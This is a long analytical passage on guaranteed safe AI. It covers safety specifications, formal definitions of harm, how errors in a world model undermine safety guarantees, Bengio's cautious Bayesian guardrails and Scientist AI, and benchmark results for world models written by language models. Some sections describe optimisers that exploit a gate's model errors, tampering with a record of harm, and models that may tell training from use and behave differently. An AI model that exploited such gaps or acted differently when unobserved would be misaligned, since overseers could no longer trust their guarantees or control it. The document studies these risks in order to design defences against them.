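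The argument does show a difficulty for well-founded agents. No computer can search chess to the end, so a strong program often uses a neural network to judge positions, as AlphaGo does in Go. That network then contains the complexity of good play, so engineers would struggle to prove how accurate its judgements are. Without a bound on its errors, the planning proof fails.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention a third route, in which developers train a black-box system, use automated interpretability tools to extract a readable policy from it, and prove that policy safe directly. The program that Michaud and colleagues extracted from a network for adding binary numbers is a very small example. Dalrymple and colleagues place this route outside guaranteed safe AI because it has no world model separate from the policy. They think it may be easier where nobody can build a good enough world model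 or verify a system against one.

This route seems more limited than they suggest, because engineers could not prove that an extracted battery policy is safe without some equation for the temperature. It could replace well-founded AI's requirement for a readable agent, but engineers would still need at least a rough model of the world.

### A written limit or an inferred objective

A safety specification in guaranteed safe AI can be satisfied completely, unlike the objectives that most AI systems pursue. Dalrymple and colleagues require this to relieve what they call "optimisation pressure". If a specification limits a battery's temperature to 60 °C, a battery at 59 °C satisfies it as fully as one at 40 °C, so the specification gives no reason to cool it further, whereas a system that maximises profit can always seek more. Specifications can also express some requirements that reward functions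 typically can't, such as comparisons with what would have happened otherwise.

Residents, insurers and the fire service could discuss whether 60 °C is safe enough, and an outsider could read the result and object to it.

However, boundedness removes the pressure only from the specification. The AI that proposes actions may still be maximising profit, and will then push against the limit. If it always draws as much as the gate allows and there is no disturbance, the battery stays at 59 °C almost permanently. If the engineers made a mistake and the real danger begins at 55 °C, a cautious human operator might rarely have entered the dangerous range, but this system would almost always be in it. A limit that is good enough for ordinary use may therefore be inadequate for a powerful optimiser.

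An agent that infers its objective could avoid some mistakes of this kind, because people often know what they want only when they see a particular case. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, a manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent has processed its first four-figure one. A written specification would lack that rule until someone added it, but an agent unsure of the manager's wishes might have asked before paying.

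But behaviour is often ambiguous evidence of what people want. Suppose the owner has always switched to grid power when the battery reached 55 °C. She may want to protect the battery, or she may have found the grid cheap. Both explanations fit the record, but when the grid first fails, one implies shutting down at 55 °C and the other implies carrying on. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data leave this ambiguity even in unlimited quantities, and that many methods of learning preferences are very sensitive to their assumptions about how people behave. They add that many of these problems also apply to assistance games. A further complaint, that learned objectives are usually unreadable, applies less to well-founded AI, which is meant to keep them readable.

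Asking people about well-chosen cases combines some advantages of both approaches. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs that give different outputs. It then asks the user whether one of those outputs is right. For example, a user who wants the items shared by two lists may be asked whether an item that appears twice in both should appear twice in the result. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark tasks, but the method produces explicit tests that anyone can check. For the battery, one question about what to do at 57 °C during a power cut would distinguish between the two explanations of the owner's behaviour.

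A written limit seems better for dangers people can name and measure, because outsiders can examine the limit. An inferred objective is more useful for the many choices such limits leave open. An owner could use both, with a well-founded agent proposing actions and a gate enforcing the temperature limit.

### Defining harm

Both approaches become much harder when the aim is to prevent harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues cite formal definitions of harm as evidence that this aim can be specified. The main proposed definition is in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). Halpern also contributed to the 2024 guaranteed safe AI paper.

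Their definition starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that describe how some affect others. Each outcome has a utility for the person concerned, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. There is also a default utility, which represents roughly how well off the person should have been. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- **H1:** The person's actual utility is below the default.
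- **H2:** There is an alternative event such that the actual event, rather than the alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

For strict harm, there is a third condition:

- **H3:** The alternative would not in fact have left the person worse off.

Suppose a driverless car detects a stationary car ahead that it will hit in 8 seconds. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. His utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if he had hit the stationary car and 1 if he had escaped injury. If the default utility is 1, H1 holds.

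H2 lets the modeller hold some facts fixed, including the fact that Bob didn't hit the stationary car. With that fact fixed, he would have been unhurt if his car had not steered into the fence, so H2 holds and the car harmed him. But if that fact is not held fixed and his car does nothing, he hits the stationary car, which is a worse collision, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. The manufacturer can argue that its policy harmed Bob but was justified.

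Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered round the obstacle in time. If he could have, and the model includes an alert as an option, H3 holds and the car strictly harmed him. The definition identifies exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about but doesn't settle who is right, and Beckers and colleagues do not claim that it does.

Choosing the default is harder than listing the options. If a customer leaves no tip, American waiters can reasonably feel harmed, because they depend on tips and nearly always get them. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, leaving none harms nobody. The causal model and the utilities can be identical in both cases, and only the default differs. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and accept that reasonable people will disagree about it.

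The same question arises if the battery's controller cuts off a tenant's heating to keep the battery's temperature down. If the tenant pays for a guaranteed supply, her default is a warm flat, so the cut harms her. If the landlord offers battery power only as an occasional extra, the default may be no battery power, in which case the cut only fails to benefit her.

Formal definitions can also differ on how much harm the same action does. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. A risky drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients recover, but doctors systematically prefer the mild one.

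*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares each drug with no treatment. By that comparison, the mild drug harms nobody, because anyone who dies after taking it would have died untreated. The risky drug harms the 10% of patients whom it kills and who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues also compare the drugs with each other, which gives harm rates of 16% for the mild drug and 20% for the risky one. The 16% equals the 20% of patients who die after taking the mild drug multiplied by the 80% chance that the risky drug would have cured them. A regulator who allowed harm to at most 15% of patients would therefore approve both drugs under the first definition and neither under the second.

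The two groups' theories are closer than these figures suggest. Richens and colleagues reply that strict harm is essentially their own definition, except that strict harm takes the largest harm over all possible default actions and applies a cut-off. They object to the freedom to choose which facts to hold fixed, while Beckers and colleagues think some such freedom is necessary.

Their argument for it is a case in which a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone there. Most people would say the drone harmed the refugees, but ARIA's example specification would not count this as harm, because the refugees would have died anyway. A more general definition by Richens and colleagues can count it as harm, but the modeller then has to choose which causal paths matter.

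Any limit on harm to a whole population also requires a rule for adding up harm to different people. Suppose a policy causes one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Beckers and colleagues point out that most people would feel very differently if the 1,000 all came from one poor minority than if they had been affected at random. The total is the same in both cases, so a limit on the total would treat them alike.

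In guaranteed safe AI, people would have to choose the default and the rule for adding up harm, then write both into the specification. A well-founded agent would have to infer them. As the tipping example shows, it would need to learn what people are entitled to expect as well as what they enjoy. It could avoid the concept of harm by maximising everyone's preferences together, but it would still need a way to weigh people's interests.

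Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the highest-level rules for compliant machines might encode "basic human values". People would have to agree on a formal version of these rules, including the default for each person a machine might affect, before a chip could enforce them.

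## How errors in the world model weaken a guarantee

Even with a perfect definition of harm, a guarantee can fail if the world model is wrong about which actions cause harm. All three proposals have this weakness. The example of the battery's blocked vent showed that one wrong assumption can make a valid proof useless. How reliable a guarantee remains depends on how often the model is wrong and whether the AI's choices lead it towards the cases where the model is wrong.

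### A bound for a model that is sometimes wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose engineers have proved that a policy is safe for n steps according to the world model. Suppose also that if the model has been right so far, its probability of being wrong at the next step is at most ε. The model is then right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof applies for as long as the model is right, so the policy is safe in the real world for n steps with at least that probability.

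| Chance of error per step, ε | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time supports only 37% confidence over 1,000 steps. For 99% confidence, the error rate per step, ε, has to be about 0.00001. A controller that acts once per second takes 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes and 86,400 in a day. Over that day, even an ε of 0.00001 supports only about 42% confidence.

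The guarantee is weaker without the condition "given that it has been right so far". If engineers know only that each step, taken separately, has an error probability of at most ε, they can guarantee only that all n steps are right with probability at least 1 − nε. For 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001, this lower bound is zero.

A stronger proof can't make up for a poor model. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of failure within the model is at most one in a million. If the model's error at each step can be as large as ε = 0.00001, the real probability of failure over 1,000 steps could still be about 1%, nearly all of it due to possible errors in the model.

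The bound is pessimistic if most errors are harmless. If only one error in 100 could lead to an unsafe outcome, engineers could count just those errors and use an ε 100 times smaller, but they would have to justify the figure of one in 100.

A bound ε on the model's chance of error at each step suits occasional misjudgments, such as those about a road surface's grip, better than an important omission that makes the model wrong from the beginning. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such an omission and no other source of error. The model then has a 90% chance of being right for the whole deployment, however long that is. But ε has to cover the first step, so it must be 0.1, and the resulting lower bound on the chance of being right for 1,000 steps is practically zero. For errors like this, it makes more sense to estimate the probability that the whole theory is wrong, as Yoshua Bengio's approach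 does.

### Where ε could come from

Engineers could estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 300,000 comparisons without an error to show with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.00001. This is easier than testing an AI for rare disasters, because every uneventful step also provides a comparison. But it is still testing, so the result holds only for situations like those tested.

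Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that physics can provide a much smaller ε in some cases, if the specification also requires the system to stay within conditions where physical theories are known to be accurate. This approach might work for a chip, but not for a hospital or a market.

Expert judgement is the remaining option for such places. Experts can often tell a good model from a bad one, but they probably can't tell an ε of 0.001 from one of 0.00001. Over 1,000 steps, that difference changes the guarantee from 37% to 99%.

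### Why a capable AI may find the errors

Suppose an AI that runs a factory has 10,000 possible actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The world model correctly classifies all the safe actions and 990 of the dangerous ones, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A gate that uses this model approves 9,010 actions, including ten dangerous ones. An AI that chose among the approved actions at random would pick a dangerous one about once in 900 steps. But dangerous actions often save money, so those ten may be the most profitable actions that the gate approves. An AI that maximises profit would then choose one of them at its first step.

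This can happen even if the AI doesn't know that the model is wrong and intends no harm, as long as it is good at finding profitable actions. Once the gate has removed the actions that the model correctly predicts to be dangerous, the search may well end at a dangerous action that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. If the ten actions were instead unprofitable, the AI would never choose them, and the model would be more reliable in use than on average. The model's average accuracy would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

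A specification can have the same problem, as the battery's temperature limit showed. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, under which a measure that normally tracks what people care about may stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

The relevant ε is therefore the error rate on the actions a particular AI chooses. This weakens the argument that developers can keep a world model when they replace the AI. A proof about permitted actions still applies to the new AI, but the model's good record may not, because a better optimiser may find errors its predecessor missed. To get a figure that holds for any AI, engineers would have to bound the model's worst error over every action the gate might approve, which is much harder than measuring its average error.

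### Building in caution

Engineers can avoid some errors by making the model less specific. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, suggest nondeterministic models of people. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

Including more possible behaviours in the world model can greatly reduce performance. Suppose the list of behaviours includes a pedestrian stepping out one metre in front of a car. A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, with no delay, must then pass every pedestrian at no more than 4 metres per second, or about 9 miles per hour. If the list includes only people who step out at least nine metres ahead, the car can travel at 27 miles per hour, but the proof does not cover anyone who steps out closer than that.

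A set of distributions is less demanding, because engineers can include rough probabilities. But the ranges widen quickly when engineers combine them. Suppose an accident requires three independent faults, each with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1. The accident then has a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. If the limit is one in ten thousand, a verifier that assumes the worst case has to reject the system, although the true risk may be 100 times below the limit.

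*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests that a system could use a range for the probability of harm to decide whether to deploy, abstain or defer. For example, with a limit of 0.05, it might deploy an action whose range is 0.01 to 0.03, abstain from one whose range is 0.08 to 0.2, and defer to a person when the range is 0.01 to 0.2. This avoids some needless refusals, but if most ranges are wide, people will have to make most of the decisions.

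Runtime monitoring and short deployments limit how long an error can last. With an ε of 0.0001, a deployment of 100 steps is safe with a probability of at least 99%. But ten such deployments in a row are no safer than one of 1,000 steps, unless engineers find and correct errors between them. Monitors can also be slow to find errors. Suppose the model predicts that a sensor fails once in 100 readings, but the true rate is twice that. The monitor would typically count two failures in the first 100 readings. A count of two or more would occur about a quarter of the time even if the model were right, so the monitor would need many more readings to distinguish the two rates. If it raised the alarm at two failures, it would often stop a system that was working as expected. Monitoring also can't prevent an accident that is the first sign of an error.

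### Bengio's cautious bound on harm

Bengio's approach keeps many theories of the world at once and weights each by its posterior probability. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the observed data raise or lower to give the posterior, as in the example of the battery's fan.

Suppose an AI proposes to raise the pressure in a chemical tank. The probability of harm is 0.001 if the safety valve is sound and 0.2 if it is corroded. The two theories each have a prior of 0.5, but the tank's past readings are 19 times more probable with a sound valve, so the posteriors are 0.95 for sound and 0.05 for corroded. The average probability of harm is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.011. If the limit is 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average approves the action, but one that uses the worst plausible theory blocks it because 0.2 is above the limit.

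The average is the better forecast if the posteriors are right, but it is not an upper bound on the real risk. The real probability is either 0.001 or 0.2, and if it is 0.2, the average is far too low.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare possible theories of the world to a committee of experts. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote could overrule her when she predicts harm. If the committee always followed its most pessimistic member, it would never underestimate the risk, but one member with an implausible theory could block every action. The paper's theorems specify how implausible a theory must be before a guardrail can safely ignore it.

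The simplest theorem covers independent observations from an unchanging source. It assumes a countable set of distinct theories, including the true one, which has a prior probability above zero. As data accumulate, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, that theory's predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

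For the tank, the products are 0.00095 for a sound valve and 0.01 for a corroded one, so the guardrail uses the corroded valve's harm probability of 0.2 and blocks the action. If further readings lowered the posterior for corrosion to 0.004, the corroded valve's product would fall to 0.0008, below the sound valve's, and the guardrail would approve the action. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

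Real data are rarely independent, since an AI's actions affect what it observes next. For such data, the paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The designer chooses δ, and then a number α smaller than δ times the true theory's prior. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any of the remaining theories predicts.

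For the tank, if δ is 0.01, α must be just below 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the guardrail keeps the corroded-valve theory until its posterior falls below about 0.005. If the valve is corroded, the chance that the guardrail ever drops that theory is at most 1%. A simpler bound in the paper divides the largest product of posterior and harm by δ times the prior. Here it gives 0.01 / 0.005 = 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

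With a million equally likely theories, the true theory's prior is one in a million, and α has to be below one in 100 million. Any theory with a posterior above α can then block an action, and some of these theories will probably predict harm from almost any action.

The guarantee also depends on the true theory being among those considered. If the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories statistically closest to it. Those theories may predict ordinary readings very well but still be badly wrong about rare accidents.

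Tampering with the record of harm is a subtler problem. In one theory, harm might mean that the tank leaks, and in another, that the alarm records a leak. While the alarm works, both theories fit the data equally well. If someone disables the alarm, later data will favour the theory about the alarm. Bengio and colleagues show that, for a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until the first failure. If the theory about leaks also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

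### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, each with ten known yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features earned a reward, and random noise changed the reward each time. If a reward exceeded a limit, the game ended in an explosion, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

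The agent considered all 1,024 possible lists as theories. With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. When an action's true probability of harm was 0.5, a high α usually led to an underestimate.

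Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list failed to prevent many explosions when it allowed a risk of up to 0.1 per action. Twenty-five actions, each carrying a risk of 0.1, would cause an explosion 93% of the time.

This is weak evidence for caution as a practical method, since the cautious guardrail clearly beat the average only by stopping almost everything. The game also favoured the theory, because the true list was always among the 1,024. A realistic setting would have far too many theories to check one by one. The researchers propose training neural networks to estimate the posteriors, so that most of the computation happens before the system is in use. One technique is the generative flow network, which learns to propose each theory with a probability close to its posterior. Dalrymple and colleagues expect larger networks and longer training to bring the estimates closer to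 the true posterior.

But if a neural network estimates the risk, an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors, which is a new version of the original problem. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems. They also don't yet know how to limit excessive caution, find the cautious theory quickly enough, or work with theories that describe only part of the world. One idea for limiting caution is to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. Another open problem is how to turn a definition of harm in ordinary language into something that can be given a probability.

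### Scientist AI

Bengio's larger plan is Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it for tasks such as researching how to build more capable AI safely. LawZero, Bengio's research organisation in Montreal, also expects it to contribute to science and act as a guardrail for AI agents. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the long-term plan is to train both a world model and an inference system from scratch to approximate the posterior.

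*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory. Developers would first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. If a website claims that a medicine is harmless, the data would record only that the website made the claim on a certain date. The Predictor would treat whether the medicine is harmless as a separate, unobserved variable and estimate its probability. This should make the Predictor less likely to repeat a claim just because many people make it.

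Developers would also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause customers to withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true after publication, the Predictor could learn to make forecasts that cause the events they predict. It would therefore learn only from a fixed set of data.

Separate, readable code would decide whether to release each answer. It would use the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the probability of a specified harm, and would withhold the answer if the increase reached a limit. This guardrail uses the Predictor's overall estimate, which averages over theories, so the estimate for the tank would be about 0.011 rather than 0.2. The designers are supposed to choose a conservative limit, but they have not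 carried over the 2024 paper's worst-case rule. A guardrail based on the upper end of a range, as in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, would be closer to that rule.

The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose answers would add too much risk even behind the guardrail. The chance is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

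Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If each misjudgement had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors might not be independent, because one blind spot, such as a failure to recognise a certain kind of manipulation, could cause most of them at once. Nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large, but could not by themselves establish that it is small.

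The theorem covers a Predictor that departs from the posterior in a harmful way, but not the danger in the tank example, where the posterior itself may be wrong. If no data suggested that the valve might be corroded, even an honest Predictor would underestimate the risk, and the paper explicitly excludes such mistakes. The paper also has to assume that the risks from many individually acceptable answers will not add up to an unacceptable total. For a deployment of limited length, designers could set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the answers.

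In other work, LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, by switching parts off or adding noise. The models could detect which sentence had been affected, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers switch parts off in this way only during training, so a model might be able to tell from its internal activity that it is in training. If it then behaved differently in use, an ε measured during training would be misleading.

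Scientist AI is still at an early stage. The 2026 theory leaves most empirical validation to future work. It specifies what the rewriting of data must achieve but does not give a finished method for it. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), existing AI systems for science usually score hypotheses with rules of thumb or experimental results and do not keep probabilities for the competing hypotheses. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as a complement to independent verification and operational controls, which seems sensible given how much the theory leaves out.

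### Does every safety method have this problem?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is their reply to the possible objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. *AI and World Models* (2026) also accepts that safety proofs depend on a world model, even if engineers complete the proofs before a system runs and check them without AI.

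The possibility that a model is wrong is a weak reason to prefer testing, because testing also relies on assumptions about the world. A manufacturer who relies on a million clean test miles assumes that future roads will be like past ones, and may never have written that assumption down. An explicit model gives critics a definite claim to dispute and a monitor predictions to compare with its sensor readings. Engineers can also include their uncertainty in the model, so that a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee.

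But the reply doesn't show that all methods depend on equally doubtful beliefs. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin was fairly safe for most people long before anyone knew how it worked. They had to assume that future patients would resemble earlier ones, but they didn't need a model of the human body. A road test can expose a car to hazards that nobody thought of, whereas a simulation contains only what its designers put in. Even an explicit model usually leaves unstated the important assumption that nothing relevant is missing from it.

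Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model. This makes it more plausible that a good model could exist, but not that people can obtain one. The AI's own knowledge may be in a form that nobody can read, and the AI can correct its mistakes as it goes. It also needs only one harmful plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might try.

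## How well explicit world models can be built today

People can write a readable world model themselves, as NET-VISA's developers did, or have an AI write one as a computer program. Since 2024, several research groups have used language models to write such programs from observations. A computer can run these programs to predict what an action will do. If the method works well enough, it will save much of the labour in guaranteed safe AI. It could also let a well-founded agent learn the structure of its model as well as the numbers in it.

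### How a language model writes a world model

WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis published in 2024, established the basic method. An agent tries actions in an unfamiliar environment and records what happens. A language model then writes a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward. If the program's predictions don't match the recorded steps, the language model revises it. The agent then uses the program to plan.

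Suppose pressing the right arrow has moved a character one cell to the right five times. A program that adds 1 to the character's position fits all five steps. On the sixth press the character is next to a wall and doesn't move, so the language model adds an exception for walls. The program now fits all six steps, but it may still be wrong about things the agent hasn't met, such as ice.

WorldCoder looks for a single program that describes the whole environment. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, argue that this works only for simple games. Their system builds its model from hundreds of small programs, called experts. The language model reads a few recorded steps and writes experts such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system turns each expert's prediction into a probability distribution, with most of the probability on the predicted value and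 a little on every other value. An expert that doesn't apply gives every value the same probability, so it has no effect. The system then multiplies the distributions together, after raising each to the power of a weight θ:

P(next value) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

Suppose the player's horizontal speed can be −2, 0 or 2. One expert predicts a move to the left and gives these speeds probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another predicts that the player stands still and gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If both weights are 1, the combined probabilities are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. If the record shows that the player usually moves, the system lowers the second expert's weight. Lowering it to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08. The system chooses the weights that make the recorded steps most probable, deletes experts with very low weights, and repeats the process when new data arrive.

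### Results on two Atari games

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which the player must avoid skulls and collect a key. For each game, the system started from a demonstration of less than a minute, and the agent could then take at most 3,000 steps of its own.

In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World's agent collected the key in both the original game and a rearranged version it had not seen. WorldCoder's agent did not, and neither did PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, even after 20 million training steps. In Pong, PoE-World's agent lost by about 12 points on average, compared with 17 for WorldCoder's. PPO lost every point when trained for 100,000 steps but won by 17 points when trained for 20 million. Explicit programs needed far less data but didn't always give the best final result.

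The models were also far from exact. On random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World correctly predicted the complete next observation 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues removed a set of rules that exclude physically impossible scenes, accuracy fell only from 31% to 30%, but the agent's plans succeeded in two of nine attempts instead of five. Average accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a model is good enough for planning.

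The system also had help that a real machine might lack. It received a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and the researchers had to patch the object detector by hand for each game.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and must discover both the rules and the goal. The score runs from 0 to 100 and compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people took when they first played it. Thinking and simulation don't count as actions, so a program that predicts the effects of actions can score higher by taking fewer of them. There are 25 public games with 183 levels, and the designers keep other games private for stricter tests.

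*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) described an early system of this kind. A coding agent wrote a model of each game, tested it against the record, simplified it and used it to plan. With GPT-5.5, it finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.

*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) made the test compulsory, submitting no move until the program exactly reproduces every recorded step. Twin then searches the program for the shortest route to the goal and submits the moves one at a time, stopping as soon as the game differs from the program's prediction. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it finished 23 games and scored 93.3.

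The rules were easier to learn than the goals, because every move gives evidence about the rules but only a finished level confirms the goal. Even so, Twin's first guess at the goal was right on 156 of the 179 levels it finished. Guaranteed safe AI avoids this difficulty when people write the specification. A well-founded agent that infers what its owner wants would face a harder version of it, because the agent would get no such confirmation when it guessed her preferences correctly.

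A model can also be wrong because the agent never tried the action that would have exposed the error. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, address this by keeping count of what each action does to each type of object. Suppose clicking on a door has opened it three times out of six. These games involve no chance, so the model must be missing something, such as whether the player holds a key. The system estimates the probability of each outcome as

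(times observed + 1) / (number of trials + number of possible outcomes),

which is 4/8 for both "opens" and "stays shut". On the system's scale of uncertainty from 0 to 1, that is a 1. If the door had opened all six times, the uncertainty would be about 0.54. An untested door also gets a 1, so the system multiplies by the number of trials when it looks for missing distinctions. This gives 6 for the unreliable door and 0 for the untested one.

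Using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4 with these estimates and 58.2 without them. Without them, it often repeated familiar actions and missed something it needed to finish a level. This is encouraging evidence that software can find some omissions in a world model by looking for them, at least where it can experiment freely.

### Is the explicit model what helps?

These systems give the AI an explicit model, but also a record of its moves, coding tools and a good deal of prompting. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tried to separate the effects by giving four versions of a coding agent the same basic tools but different instructions. With GPT-5.5 at the higher of two effort settings, the version that only had to keep written notes about the game scored 72.5. The version that also had to maintain a program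 scored 69.7, the one that also had to simplify its program regularly scored 73.1, and the one that also had to test its program against the record scored 74.8.

The version with a tested program performed best in every matched comparison, sometimes narrowly. In the main study, it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the version with notes, measured in tokens weighted by price. Simply requiring a program made no consistent difference. Using a better language model usually mattered more than any of these instructions. The version with notes could still write temporary scripts, so the study doesn't show that code is unnecessary.

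Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) found in *Tycho* that an agent with a more accurate model could score lower. In one version of their system, software ordered a repair whenever the model failed a test. In another, the agent decided when to request a model. The first version produced models that reproduced observed steps much more accurately, but its agent scored 83.1, compared with 88.5 in the second. Each version was run only once, so the difference could be partly luck. It fits the Atari result, since a model may be accurate about details that don't affect the next decision.

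Results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the harness matters, meaning the software that runs the model and supplies its tools.

| How GPT-5.6 Sol played | Required to keep a program as a world model? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, without a coding harness | No | 7.8 |
| Off-the-shelf coding harness | No | 61.1 |
| Rodionov's harness, with written notes | No | 92.3 |
| Twin | Yes | 93.3 |
| Rodionov's harness, with a tested program | Yes | 99.0 |
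| Tycho | Optional | 100.0 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because Tycho used a higher effort setting than Twin or the two versions of Rodionov's harness shown here, and the score for direct play may come from a different set of games. But the harness with written notes scored within a point of Twin, so most of the gain over the off-the-shelf harness doesn't seem to require an explicit program.

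General models are also improving quickly without an explicit world model. Frontier systems scored below 1 when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. By August, Claude Opus 5, playing directly, had a verified score of 30.2 on the semi-private games. The much higher scores in the table are mostly on the public games, which the designers consider easier. GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after those games. Skoutnev and colleagues point out that its training data end in February 2026, before the games' release, but Rodionov does not rule out that it had encountered them.

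In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier needs an explicit model, which matters more than a small gain in score. Rodionov's results are reassuring because requiring a tested program never lowered the score in his matched comparisons, though it took more computation.

### ARIA's tools and the supply-chain project

Factories and hospitals don't have exact, programmed rules like a game's, so ARIA's programme is also developing modelling tools for people who know such places well. According to its updated thesis of May 2026, modellers already have many specialised languages, including differential equations for continuous change and Petri nets for processes that run side by side. Modelling a single machine may require several of these. For instance, a pump's software switches between a few modes while the pressure changes continuously and parts fail at random.

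ARIA is basing its planned common language for all such models on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things fit together. It chose category theory because many modelling languages can be treated as diagrams of connected parts. ARIA compares its most ambitious version of the project to the relational model of 1970, the basis of SQL databases. It lists 22 theory projects, which are supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages. In May 2026 ARIA still described this as a goal, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

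ARIA has asked these teams for languages whose models "soundly over approximate" the domains they describe. Such a model must allow everything the real system can do, though it may also allow things the system can't. If a pump takes between two and four seconds to stop, a model that allows one to five seconds is sound. A model that always predicts three seconds may be more accurate on average, but a proof based on it could fail whenever the pump takes four.

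ARIA is also funding tools that help people write models with AI and find hidden assumptions in them. It expects people to spend more of their effort on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. Its reading list includes CatColab, a Topos Institute tool for building formal models together.

The supply-chain project SAILS shows how much of the work is gathering knowledge. Its team, led by the heads of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains. It then built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, identified promising uses for safeguarded AI, and began working with industrial partners. ARIA's summary gives no figures for the models' accuracy. The project is good evidence that specialists can contribute to an explicit model of a real industry, but it doesn't establish that the model is good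 enough to support a guarantee.

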